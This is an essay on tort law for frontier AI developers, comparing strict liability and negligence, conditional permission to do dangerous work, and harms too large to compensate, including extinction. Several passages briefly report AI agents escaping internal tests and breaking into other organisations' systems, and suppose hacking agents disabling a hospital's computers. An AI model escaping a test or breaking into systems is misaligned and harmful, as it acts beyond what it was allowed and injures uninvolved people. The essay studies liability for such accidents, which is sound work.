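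Courts usually start with what the industry does, but they can find that a whole industry takes too little care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. A court could similarly decide that every AI developer was testing too little. It would need expert help, though, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many of the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies.

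Like Porcaro, Weil thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply. He also thinks it does more to encourage research. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a project with a 10 per cent chance of finding a technique that would prevent $500 million of expected harm. On average, the project would prevent $50 million of harm, so a developer that had to pay for that harm would fund it. Under negligence, skipping such a speculative project would probably not count as careless. Finding the technique might even cost the developer money, because courts could then expect developers to use it.

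Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm, which can be difficult. Under negligence, she usually also has to prove that she would not have been harmed if the developer had been careful. For example, if the developer skipped a test, she must show that the test would have prevented her injury. Weil thinks this could be nearly impossible with models that nobody fully understands.

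Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan worries that judges would be less generous to victims if carelessness no longer came up at trial, though he calls this speculative. A victim could presumably still offer evidence of carelessness under strict liability if it helped to prove causation.

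### Is it safer not to know?

Companies with dangerous products sometimes have a reason not to study them closely. A worrying test result can show that the product causes harm and that the company knew, and this knowledge makes punitive damages more likely. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for drugs or cars, because regulators do less to make AI developers test their products and report what they find. This is troubling because the public depends largely on the developers to discover what the models can do.

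It isn't clear whether strict liability leads to better or worse decisions than negligence. In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks as one possible remedy. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought this was unlikely to be the right solution and might be worse than the problem.

Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw. The flaw would cause 100 of expected harm, and fixing it would cost 10. A strictly liable developer that skips the test expects to pay 20 (20 per cent of 100). If it runs the test and fixes any flaw it finds, it expects to spend 3 (1 plus 20 per cent of 10), so it runs the test.

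Now suppose the rule is negligence, and the test is so new that no court would consider it careless to skip it. If the developer doesn't test, it pays nothing. If it tests and finds the flaw, it has to spend 10 on the repair or be negligent for leaving the flaw in place. Testing therefore costs it 3 on average, so it is better off not testing. A court could change this by treating the failure to test as negligent, but only if it knew the test was worth doing.

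So strict liability encourages testing in this example, assuming victims can always prove which model hurt them. If they could prove it only 5 per cent of the time, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay just 1 if it skipped the test, so it would skip it. Testing would save the developer money only if it expected victims to succeed more than 15 per cent of the time.

Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest on this question. Under strict liability, a developer has more to lose from evidence that its model caused the harm, because it can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. He points out that a developer whose customers use a model over the internet can keep logs that show who used it for an attack, whereas if the developer publishes the weights, a victim may never learn which model the attacker used. A company trying only to minimise its liability might therefore publish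 the weights, although doing so is more dangerous. Under negligence, a court might at least find that the release was careless.

The same problem could arise after an agent escapes from an internal test. The best evidence is often in the developer's own records, and the victims may not know where the attack came from. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's model broke into learned of it from Anthropic. A company that discloses an accident can still hope to avoid liability under negligence by showing that it was careful, whereas under strict liability it is more or less admitting that it owes damages. Strict liability therefore gives a developer more reason to look for dangers before an accident, but it also discourages the developer from disclosing an accident that has happened.

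Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about negligence. They argue that good records reduce a responsible developer's liability by showing that it took care. They draw on research into nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This can be reconciled with Ramakrishnan's view. Records help a developer that found a problem and fixed it but hurt one that carried on regardless, and a developer deciding whether to investigate doesn't yet know which it will be.

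Records of what the developer knew could still be used against it under strict liability. A victim who could win without them might use them to ask for punitive damages or to persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could deal with part of the problem directly by requiring developers to investigate certain risks, keep logs and report escapes. Van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest that the law could count a developer's investigations as evidence that it was careful. That would help under negligence but not under strict liability, where being careful is no defence.

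Finally, negligence lawsuits can bring out more information. A victim who has to prove carelessness has a reason to demand a company's internal documents and question its engineers, whereas a victim who needs to prove only causation may not bother. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, for example, the family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan accepts that such investigations are valuable, but he doesn't think the law should make an injured person with a strong claim carry out an expensive one for everyone else's benefit. He also expects victims to keep looking for evidence of bad behaviour under strict liability, because it leads to larger awards.

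### Evidence from mines and factories

Nearly all of this is theory about how a company would behave if it knew the law and wanted to keep its costs down. The best historical comparison may be no-fault workers' compensation, which replaced negligence in most American states in the early twentieth century. In a 1976 study, the economist James Chelius compared states and found that death rates from machinery accidents fell after the change. Price Fishback later found that deaths in coal mining rose.

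A plausible explanation is that factory owners could put guards on machines, but mine owners could not easily watch men who worked alone underground. If miners became less careful once they could count on compensation, that would be the effect on victims that Shavell described. Neither result is a clean test of strict liability, because workers' compensation limited how much employers had to pay and covered their employees, not strangers.

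Ramakrishnan quotes the claim that "a number of empirical studies" have found that the bad publicity from a lawsuit deters more than the damages do. If that is right, it favours negligence, since losing a negligence case is more embarrassing than paying for an accident that nobody could have prevented. But the cited studies date from 1983 and 1993 and concern corporate offenders and criminal fraud, so it is hard to know how far they apply to a software company whose agent broke into a server.

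None of this research is about AI. Researchers could study workers' compensation because states changed their laws at different times and had thousands of similar accidents. No state seems to have made frontier AI developers strictly liable, and there are only a handful of them. If one state changed its law, each developer would probably respond with one nationwide policy, so researchers would have little to compare.

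## Can an activity be permitted only on condition that its harm is repaired?

Economists see the money a blaster pays after an accident as a way to influence what he does beforehand. Some lawyers and philosophers think that paying is part of what makes the blasting acceptable. On this view, called conditional permission here, a person may do something dangerous but worthwhile only if he repairs the harm that follows. A neighbour whose leg is crushed by a quarry's blasting can complain about being left to pay for the surgeon, but not about the blasting itself.

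### A storm in Duluth

Discussions of this question usually start with *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), a Supreme Court of Minnesota case about a ship that battered a dock. The steamship Reynolds finished unloading at Duluth on the night of 27 November 1905, in a wind of 50 miles an hour that was still rising. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up until the storm died down on the 29th, replacing each rope as it frayed or broke, sometimes with a thicker one, while the waves threw the ship against the dock.

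The dock's owners called this careless. The court thought it was good seamanship, but still made the ship's owner pay $500 because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately holding it where it would damage the dock. The judges compared the owner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but ought to pay for it once he can. They added that if the crew had moored the ship with a valuable cable they found lying on the dock, nobody would doubt that the cable's owner could recover its value.

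Two judges dissented. Justice Lewis read the majority as accepting that the ship's owner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, and he couldn't see why replacing a worn rope should make the owner liable. He also thought that people who let ships use their dock by contract accept the risk of storm damage. The second point is a good one, since the parties could have agreed in advance who would pay for such damage, but it doesn't apply to someone who happens to live beside a quarry.

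In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an example that involves no contract. A hiker caught in a blizzard finds a locked cabin, breaks a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone agrees that the hiker was right to break in and that he should pay for the furniture. Feinberg argued that the owner still had a right to his cabin, even though the hiker was justified in acting against it. Some philosophers say that the hiker infringed the right without violating it, and reserve "violate" for unjustified cases.

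The hiker's debt doesn't prove this by itself, because a restaurant customer also owes money and has infringed nobody's rights. Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, suggests a way to tell these two kinds of debt apart. A customer who leaves without paying wrongs the restaurant for the first time when he walks out. If the ship's owner had refused to pay for the dock, that would have been a second wrong, after a justified first one.

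### Keeton's insured blaster

Robert Keeton, an American law professor, applied the idea to accidents in *Conditional Fault in the Law of Torts* (1959). He thought that some conduct is reasonable in itself but blameworthy if the person makes no provision for compensating those it may hurt. Suppose two contractors blast near houses with equal care, but one is insured and the other has neither insurance nor money. On Keeton's view, only the second is blameworthy, for starting work without any way to pay for the damage it might cause.

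This version avoids a puzzle about timing, because Keeton's contractor can meet the condition before he blasts. If blasting on Monday were permissible only if the contractor paid for the damage on Friday, nobody could tell on Monday whether he was acting permissibly, and it would be strange if Friday's payment could change whether he had acted permissibly on Monday.

In *Strict Liability Wrongs*, Keating (2014) describes the wrong as harming without repairing, which places it later than the harm itself. In *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong*, which is about activities that interfere with neighbours' use of their land, he says that an injurer does wrong by failing to volunteer payment for harm it was justified in doing. On this view, a company that knows it has damaged someone's house does wrong by waiting to see whether she sues.

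### On what day does the quarry do wrong?

Suppose a quarry's careful blast crushes a neighbour's leg on 1 June, and the quarry pays her in full on 1 July. Goldberg and Zipursky (2016), in *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability*, would probably say that the quarry has done no wrong. They regard torts in general as wrongs, though ones defined so strictly that people who mean well can still commit them. Their one exception is liability for abnormally dangerous activities, where they think the law sometimes makes people pay who have done nothing wrong. They defend the law for doing so, but describe this narrow field as an odd part of tort law.

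Keating agrees that the quarry did nothing wrong on 1 June, but he would say it acted wrongly in July if it had refused to pay. His reply to Goldberg and Zipursky, *Is There Really No Liability Without Fault?* (2017), argues that doing the harm may be justifiable even though failing to repair it is not.

John Gardner would say the quarry did wrong on 1 June. He distinguished duties to try from duties to succeed. A duty to take reasonable care is closer to a duty to try. A duty not to injure people by blasting is a duty to succeed, and the quarry breaches it when the rock hits the neighbour, however careful it was. Gardner thought that the reasons behind a duty still apply after it is breached. The quarry had reasons not to crush the neighbour's leg, and after the injury those are reasons to do the next best thing, which is to pay for her treatment and replace her lost wages.

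Papayannis also thinks there is a duty not to harm, but he accuses Keating of confusing reasons for taking a risk with reasons for doing harm. A prisoner whose captors make him play Russian roulette may have a good reason to pull the trigger, if it is his only chance of escape, but he has no good reason to kill himself. Similarly, there are good reasons to let the quarry blast, but none to crush anyone's leg. This seems right, and it shows that the quarry case differs from that of the hiker, who had a good reason to burn the chairs.

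Papayannis also objects that Keating's account gives a person's body less protection from a blasting firm, which need only pay for the injuries it causes, than from a cyclist, who must not cause them. This objection is less convincing, because strict liability adds to the protection of negligence law. The firm must still take reasonable care, as the cyclist must, and a neighbour can sue for negligence if it doesn't.

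A duty to succeed is problematic because no quarry can guarantee success. Papayannis replies that the law often imposes duties people can't always fulfil. Every driver's attention wanders sometimes, but a man who causes his first accident this way after thirty years has still breached his duty of care. The quarry could also ensure that it fulfils its duty by never blasting, but it is a little odd to permit blasting while imposing a duty that the quarry can be sure of fulfilling only if it doesn't blast.

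Cappelletti, in *Justifying Harm-Based Strict Liability*, thinks that harming without repairing is a moral wrong rather than a legal one. Legal procedure gives him some support, because a harmed neighbour can sue without first asking for money and being refused. Keating, in *Seven Critics*, responds to this and related objections and believes he can answer most of them.

On all these views, the neighbour gets the same sum as long as the quarry can pay, but the views differ on what, if anything, a bankrupt quarry has done wrong. If the liability involves no wrong, the quarry merely has an unpaid debt. For Keating, the quarry has wronged her by leaving the harm unrepaired, and for Keeton, it may have been wrong to start blasting.

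### A near-certain injury and a 5 per cent chance

The judges in *Vincent* said that the ship's owner would have owed nothing if the ropes had snapped without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. This makes the case awkward to apply to accidents. The crew of the Reynolds chose to let the dock take the damage, while a careful blaster chooses only to risk damage, so harm from a stray rock seems closer to harm from the drifting ship than from the moored one.

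In *What Is a Tort?*, Ramakrishnan (2026) uses two cases to show how serious this difficulty is. In the first, a driver escapes a threat to her life by turning towards a pedestrian, knowing that she will almost certainly hit him and injure him fairly badly. American law requires her to compensate him, even if she was right to turn. The claim is for battery, a tort of intentional contact, and the law treats her near-certainty as intention. In the second case, turning carries only a 5 per cent chance of the same injury, but she does hit him. The claim is then for negligence, and she owes nothing because she acted reasonably.

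Twenty drivers who each take the 5 per cent chance will on average injure one pedestrian, about as many as the first driver injures alone, yet only the first driver's victim gets compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that any plausible and consistent set of principles supports this difference. But treating all the drivers alike leads to conclusions that most people reject. If they all have to pay, we move towards Epstein's rule that people generally owe for the harm they cause. If none of them do, it is hard to see why the ship's owner or the hiker should pay either.

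Ramakrishnan thinks the moral principles behind battery and negligence may conflict. English and American judges can mostly tolerate this because the two torts have separate rules, and a court deciding one kind of case seldom has to reconcile it with the other. Countries that put their law into a single code face more pressure to be consistent. Ramakrishnan says the wish to tie responsibility to fault led German lawyers to cut back strict liability considerably and to reinterpret some older rules in terms of fault.

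He also denies that people must have done wrong before they can owe compensation. In his view, torts are rough categories for identifying when someone is morally liable to pay, and justifiably putting other people at risk is sometimes enough to make someone liable. He therefore doesn't think blasting needs the special treatment that Goldberg and Zipursky give it. But this leaves open which justified risks make someone liable, and his example of the two drivers shows that ordinary moral judgments about this are inconsistent.

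Keating could try to close the gap between certain harm and a risk of harm by looking at the whole activity. Papayannis quotes him as saying that accidental harm is statistically certain once an activity is large enough. The quarry in the earlier example exposed each of 500 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury each year. If those risks are independent, the chance that it injures no one in twenty years is about 1 in 22,000. An owner who opens such a quarry is choosing that somebody will get hurt, although he doesn't know who, much as the crew chose to damage the dock.

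This works for the quarry but not for a firm that sets off a single blast with a 7.5 per cent chance of wrecking a house, though the law makes that firm pay too. It also covers the parcel company, whose vans are just as certain to hit someone eventually. Papayannis adds that it even covers carelessness, since with enough driving, some drivers will get distracted. Yet nobody concludes that distracted drivers have no duty to avoid harming people and need only pay afterwards.

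Perhaps certainty matters less than the Minnesota judges thought. Suppose that instead of burning the furniture, the hiker lights the owner's stove with great care, and a spark sets the cabin on fire. He chose only a small chance of damage, but he could hardly refuse to pay the owner by calling the fire bad luck. This doesn't settle the quarry's case, though, since only the emergency gave the hiker a right to be in the cabin, while the quarry is on its own land.

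A better reason for asking more of the quarry than of the driver is that the quarry had time to prepare. The driver had a second or two to decide, whereas the quarry spent months planning and could have bought insurance. This fits well with Keeton's condition, which requires people to make provision in advance. But the parcel company also had time, so conditional permission needs something like Honoré's requirement of special danger to explain why the law singles out blasting.

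### Paying for a licence

If paying for harm makes an activity permissible, the payment starts to look like the price of a licence to endanger people. The New York Court of Appeals came close to granting such a licence in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement* (1970). People living near a cement works had complained of dirt, smoke and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million, and the permanent damage to the neighbours' property came to about $185,000. The court ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid the neighbours for that damage. Judge Jasen, dissenting, objected that the court was licensing a continuing wrong for a fee.

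Keating cites the case as an example of a company that may operate so long as it pays for the harm it causes. Papayannis replies that the company was never entitled to pollute its neighbours' land, even if it could have avoided doing so only by buying all the land around the plant at unreasonable expense.

Jasen's complaint would be decisive if payment were the only condition, because no one should be allowed to break a neighbour's leg as long as they pay for it. But conditional permission also requires that the activity be worth doing and that people do it with reasonable care. A blasting firm that left out its $1,000 barrier would still be negligent, even if it offered to pay for any harm it caused.

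There are also things that nobody may do to others even if he compensates them. Keating puts liability for these acts in a separate group of strict liabilities, which protect people's control over their bodies and property. He gives the example of a doctor who cured a patient by operating on her ear without her permission. The doctor wronged her although she was better off, and being ready to return his fee would not have made the operation permissible.

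### Neighbours who never agreed

The owners of the dock in Duluth did not agree to the damage, and the law would not have let them prevent it by untying the ship. Two years earlier, in *Ploof v Putnam*, a Vermont court had held a dock owner liable for the harm that followed when his employee cast off a boat that had tied up without permission in a storm. So in an emergency an owner may have to put up with the damage and accept money for it.

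In 1972, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave lawyers the standard terms for this question, "property rule" and "liability rule." Under a property rule, others need the owner's consent to take something and must pay whatever he asks. Under a liability rule, they can take or damage it without his consent but must pay an amount that a court sets. *Vincent* applies a liability rule to docks in storms, and strict liability for blasting applies one to the houses and bodies of people nearby.

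A liability rule and a property rule divide the gains differently. Suppose staying at the dock saved a ship worth $50,000. Under a liability rule, the dock's owners get $500 to cover their damage and the ship's owner keeps $49,500. Under a property rule, the dock's owners could have asked $40,000 for permission to stay. Nozick objected to letting people cross others' boundaries and merely compensate them, partly because the person who crosses then gets the whole gain. In a storm, letting the ship's owner keep the gain seems fair, because asking $40,000 for two nights at a dock would be extortion.

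But a quarry owner, unlike someone caught in a storm, has time to bargain. The owner could visit the neighbours before opening and offer each of them $200 a year to accept a risk with an expected cost of $100. The main argument against requiring this is that there are 500 neighbours, and any one of them could block the project or demand most of the profit. That is a good reason not to give each neighbour a veto, but it doesn't explain why they should get none of the gain.

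The kind of loss also matters. According to Papayannis, Keating treats the dock and the ship as interchangeable property whose full value can be stated in dollars. A leg's value can't be stated that way, and $100,000 won't put the neighbour back where she was. Keating himself calls repair "second-best" to respecting people's rights. The less money can replace a loss, the harder it is to tell people that they must accept the risk because someone will pay them if it goes wrong, so conditional permission is more convincing for damaged property than for serious injuries.

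The people AI puts at risk may not live under the government that permits it. A town council might approve a quarry on its residents' behalf, and they can vote against the council at the next election. If an American developer's AI agent disables the computers of a hospital abroad, the patients never had such a vote, so the promise of repair may be the only thing the developer can offer them in return for the risk.

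### What the developer needs before it starts

The ship's owner in *Vincent* was likely to be able to pay, because the decision that damaged the dock also saved a more valuable ship. The starving man may pay later because he would otherwise die. A company that spends months preparing to test hundreds of hacking agents is in neither position. If it may run the test only on condition that it repairs the harm, it needs the means to do so before the test begins.

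A developer might claim a kind of necessity, arguing that a less careful rival will build the same system if it waits. Even if that is true, *Vincent* gives the developer little help, because the owner of the Reynolds had to pay for the damage to the dock even though necessity allowed the ship to stay there.

Suppose the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $2 billion of damage to other people's systems, and the developer has $500 million in cash and insurance. If the accident happened, the victims would get only a quarter of what they were owed. The developer would therefore fail the condition, even though it could easily pay the expected harm of $2 million, because the condition requires it to repair the harm that actually happens. To meet the condition, it would have to find another $1.5 billion of cover or shrink the test until it could do no more than $500 million of damage.

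Nobody can set money aside for every conceivable accident. A hiker who lights a stove to keep warm might start a forest fire, but he would freeze if he had to insure against that first. A reasonable condition would cover only the kinds of harm that make the activity unusually dangerous, the same limit that kept the mink farmer from recovering damages. For hacking agents, that would include break-ins to real systems and any resulting physical harm, such as a hospital losing power.

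The developer must also be able to find out whom it has hurt, which OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to do after the break-ins of 2026. If Keating is right that injurers should come forward, a developer needs records that let it trace what its agents did, and staff who will contact the victims without waiting for a lawsuit. On Keating's account, the wrong is failing to repair the harm, and keeping quiet about an accident to avoid paying is a clear case of it.

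Requiring repair makes an internal test easier to justify than publishing a model's weights, because a developer may never learn that a copy on a stranger's computer did any damage. If the developer is responsible for some of that damage, it gave up much of its ability to repair the harm when it published the weights. The same condition would apply to a university that gave a dangerous model away. The university would need enough money to cover the resulting harm and a way to hear from the people harmed.

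## What follows when the harm could not be compensated?

A university that gives away a dangerous model could set money aside for the harm it causes, but no amount of money can compensate for some harms. A quarry whose rock crushes a neighbour's leg can pay her $100,000, which she can spend on a surgeon, but it cannot compensate her if the rock kills her. Anyone who thinks dangerous work is acceptable because somebody will pay for the harm has to explain what follows when nobody can compensate the victim.

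### Four ways for payment to fail

The most common case is a single death. English judges once held that a tort claim was personal and ended when the victim died. In 1846 Parliament passed a statute, now called Lord Campbell's Act, that let dependent relatives recover the money they would probably have received from the dead person, and American states copied it. But the damages go to survivors, mostly for their own losses. Keating points out in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* that hardly any American court awards damages for what the life was worth to the person who lost it.

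One result is that an injurer can pay less for killing someone than for maiming him. Keating cites jury verdicts in New York City from 1984 to 1993, which averaged over $1 million for a wrongful death and over $3 million for one category of non-fatal injuries. Larger awards for death would narrow that gap but would not repair the loss. In 1986 a family's lawyer told a West Virginia court that the family would not have traded their relative's life for $10 million, and the court agreed, adding that they would not have traded it for $1 billion either.

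In the second case, the harm is more than anyone could pay for. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh new rules, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. If an accident killed a million people, the policy would provide $10,000 for each. The families would still have a claim, and a court could share out whatever the company had left.

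A larger disaster might leave no court to order compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of military AI systems that start or escalate a war. People disagree about how likely such catastrophes are, but Tran expects that no single state could put them right. Many victims would survive, but nobody could make the developer compensate them, even if it had the money.

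The last case is human extinction. In the other three cases, somebody still owes something to somebody else, but extinction would leave no developers, victims or relatives alive to owe or collect a debt.

### A limit on acting, or only a debt?

If permission to do something dangerous depends on repairing the harm, it seems to lapse when repair is impossible. Robert Nozick (1974) says in a parenthesis in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a policy that allows injuries if the injurer pays compensation in effect forbids any injury that nobody could compensate. Such a policy rules out risking extinction or the collapse of the courts. It also rules out activities that could do more damage than the developer can pay for, until the developer finds more money or makes the activity safer.

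But the same reasoning forbids risking even one death, so it would rule out quarries, buses and ambulances, which all occasionally kill people. A supporter of conditional permission could reply that the condition requires only as much repair as is possible, such as supporting the dead neighbour's children. This would permit quarrying, but taken literally it would also permit risking extinction, because no repair would be possible afterwards and so none would be required. Conditional permission therefore has to require some minimum amount of repair, and it is not obvious what that minimum should be.

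Fletcher's theory of reciprocity gives a more gradual limit. Payment can't compensate a neighbour who dies, so when the danger is death, the imbalance of risk becomes a reason not to endanger her. That reason gets stronger as the imbalance grows. It hardly restricts drivers, who endanger one another about equally, but it restricts a developer that could kill billions of people who pose no comparable threat to it.

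The benefit principle determines who should bear a loss, but it can't shift a loss that nobody can repair. If the neighbour dies, she bears the worst of the loss and the quarry's owner keeps the profit. That seems unfair, but the principle alone doesn't imply that he should have given up the profit. Bramwell's version does, because he thought a machine should stop if it couldn't earn enough to cover the damage it did. No company could earn enough to cover a million deaths. His test is less useful for a single death, because the result depends on the price we put on a life, and many lethal machines would pass if we used the amount relatives can recover in court.

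Outcome responsibility mostly concerns what people owe after they have caused harm. If a developer's agent kills a hospital patient, the developer owes her family an explanation and perhaps money, whether or not either repairs the loss. It would owe them the same things if the courts had collapsed and no one could enforce the obligation. But owing these things afterwards doesn't amount to a duty not to run the agent. Honoré's comparison with betting comes closer to limiting the risks a developer may take. He thought it fair to hold people responsible for bad luck partly because most of them win more often than they lose. That defence doesn't cover a bet that could kill everyone, including people who had nothing to gain from it.

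On the incentive argument, liability does little good when nobody can collect the damages. Suppose the developer with $500 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $2 billion of damage could remove the risk with a safeguard costing $1 million. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than $500 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 and it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the accident would cause extinction, the threat of a lawsuit adds no incentive, because the accident would also kill the developer's staff.

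The economists' standard still sets a limit, because it counts a death as a loss even if nobody pays compensation. If the expected harm outweighs the benefits, someone has to stop the activity by means other than the threat of damages.

### Broken arms and Russian roulette

Nozick asked why society shouldn't let people do anything to one another as long as they pay compensation. Part of his answer is that people would live in fear. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that if he does he will pay you $2,000, enough to compensate you fully for the injury. You would probably spend the month afraid. If he never touches you, you get nothing for that fear. If such attacks were allowed, people would fear attackers in general, so no single attacker would owe them compensation for it. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit such acts even when attackers could fully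 compensate the people they hurt.

This argument supports some protection against developers who openly take lethal risks, but only if people are afraid. Nozick notes that a low enough probability may dispel fear. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction might frighten hardly anyone, and a risk that a developer kept secret would frighten nobody outside the company.

Nozick sees three options for an act that only risks harm. Society can prohibit it, permit it if the person who does it compensates anyone he hurts, or permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Compensating only the people who get hurt is much cheaper to administer, but it doesn't help someone who dies.

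Nozick suggests a way to pay people for a risk of death while they are still alive. The law could require payments to the estates of people killed, and anyone at risk could sell the right to that payment in advance. Suppose a quarry exposes a neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year, and would owe her estate $5 million if it killed her. A company that bought many such rights might pay her up to $5,000 a year for hers. Nozick accepts that this wouldn't fully compensate anyone who died, but people might find it reasonable beforehand.

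The scheme works for quarries because the company outlives the neighbour. If the risk were a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the same right would have an expected value of $5 on paper, but nobody would buy it because no buyer would be alive to collect the payment.

Nozick is torn about people who take risks without enough money or insurance to cover the harm. Letting them go ahead exposes others to harm that may not be fully compensated, but stopping them restricts many people who would never have hurt anyone. His example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without an accident. Nozick thinks that if the public forbids him to drive in order to protect itself, it should compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis.

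Nozick thinks the public owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on other people, or to a manufacturer it stops from using an unusually dangerous process, if the manufacturer has other profitable options. A frontier developer seems much closer to that manufacturer than to the epileptic driver. Describing its work as writing software, which plenty of people do, doesn't seem to change this, because Nozick points out that Russian roulette is also a way of "having fun". By this reasoning, a government could stop a sufficiently dangerous training run without paying the developer for its lost profits.

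That still leaves the question of how much danger is enough. Nozick considers a rule that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to that person exceeds a fixed amount. But people who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so the fixed amount could hardly be more than a penny. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is an expected loss of $10, or a thousand pennies. Under this rule, nearly everyone who drives regularly would violate somebody's rights. Nozick admits that he has no principled place to draw the line.

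### More care than it is worth

Keating would let lethal activities continue but require more care. Suppose a quarry kills a neighbour once every ten years on average, and makes a profit of $3 million a year. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $1 million a year. There are three precautions it could take, one after another:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected deaths a year afterwards | Value of the deaths it prevents each year |
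|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger barriers | $400,000 | 0.05 | $500,000 |
| Clearing the area before each blast | $600,000 | 0.025 | $250,000 |
| Cutting the rock without explosives | $5 million | close to 0 | almost $250,000 |

A cost-benefit test requires only the barriers, because the other precautions cost more than the deaths they prevent. Keating describes two stricter standards in American safety law. The feasibility standard requires a company to reduce significant risks as far as it can without threatening the activity's long-term survival, so the quarry would also have to clear the area. The safety standard requires the company to remove all significant risk, even if that would put it out of business. For example, a 1996 law on pesticides in food requires "reasonable certainty that no harm will result".

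Keating thinks these standards make up for a gap in tort law, which has least to offer the victims of the worst injuries. He accepts cost-benefit reasoning for a case like the ship that damaged the dock in Duluth, because money can pay for the repairs. Death and serious injury are different because they take away a person's ability to pursue any goal, and few benefits add as much to anyone's life as these harms take away. For the same reason, Keating says in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* that negligence law itself should expect more care against severe, irreparable injuries than against mild ones.

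Keating's critics think this wastes money. Clearing the area costs $600,000 a year and prevents one death every 40 years, or $24 million for each life saved. The same money might save several people if the quarry gave it to a good ambulance service. Keating replies that the owner owes this protection to the neighbours, because he profits from the danger and they may die from it. We should not, he argues, treat the owner and the neighbours as one person deciding how to spend a single budget. He adds that when miners are trapped underground, rescuers don't stop to calculate whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

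This is a good argument for making the quarry spend more of its profit on safety, but the feasibility standard is a poor guide to a risk of extinction. It doesn't require precautions that would end the activity, so a developer could satisfy it by taking every precaution it could afford and still have a substantial chance of killing everyone. Keating opposes banning mining or blasting because they normally benefit everyone and banning them would do more harm than the accidents. A developer can't just assume the same of AI if the accident would kill everyone.

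The safety standard fits better, but no frontier developer could promise reasonable certainty of no harm. The standard also still requires somebody to decide which risks are significant. Keating doesn't think a one-in-a-billion risk of an allergic reaction makes a product unsafe. That seems right for gloves, because even if everyone on earth wore them, they would harm about eight people. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would also kill about eight people on average, but it isn't obvious that we should treat the two risks alike.

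### What could each person accept?

Contractualists try to avoid adding up lives and money. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing a man called Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. No single person's discomfort is as bad as Bob's death, so we may not kill him, however many people are uncomfortable.

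This test is harder to apply to risks. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris. About ten of them will be injured, including Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. If we ask what each person could accept beforehand, as the philosopher Johann Frick does, Jeb's objection is weak, because people take similar risks whenever they cycle to work. If we ask after the injury, the rule permitting flights seems unacceptable, because losing an arm is much worse than missing a holiday.

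Endörfer thinks that judging risks beforehand leads to a callous result. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. Before anyone is hurt, a promise to pay that sum to whoever is injured is worth 50 cents to each person under the flight paths, so the airlines could pay everyone 50 cents and then leave Jeb injured in his field. If we instead judge the case after the injury, the airlines must compensate Jeb fully, and the flights may continue if they do.

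This compromise isn't available if the debris kills Jeb. The strict version of the second approach would then forbid air travel and most of modern life. Endörfer argues, however, that the approach forbids less than its critics think, even where compensation isn't feasible. The philosopher Rüger also thinks contractualists should revise the second approach and abandon Frick's.

Neither approach deals well with extinction. Under Frick's, each person considers only her own risk. A one-in-a-million chance of dying is the same to her whether she would die alone or with eight billion others, so she has no extra reason to object to a danger that threatens everyone.

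The approach that looks at results afterwards has a stranger problem. As Endörfer describes it, this approach counts a harm in full if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. The debris meets that condition because ten million people face separate risks. But suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Each person's risk is the same as Jeb's, but the chance that anyone will die is also only one in a million. Contractualists might therefore discount these deaths heavily, though they disagree about how. They could object more to an airline that will injure ten people than to a developer that might kill everyone.

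A contractualist could reply that extinction is worse for each person than an ordinary death, because she also loses her children and everything she hoped would outlast her. That is plausible, and it makes each person's objection stronger, but not billions of times stronger.

### Adding up the lives

Expected-value reasoning can be applied to harms of any size. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines an AI system that could cause either of two disasters. One would kill a million people and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The other is human extinction, which is a hundred times less likely, at one in a million. The expected deaths are 100 from the smaller disaster and 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million a life, the total expected harm is $81 billion. Someone who cared only about expected value would permit the system if its total benefits were greater than that.

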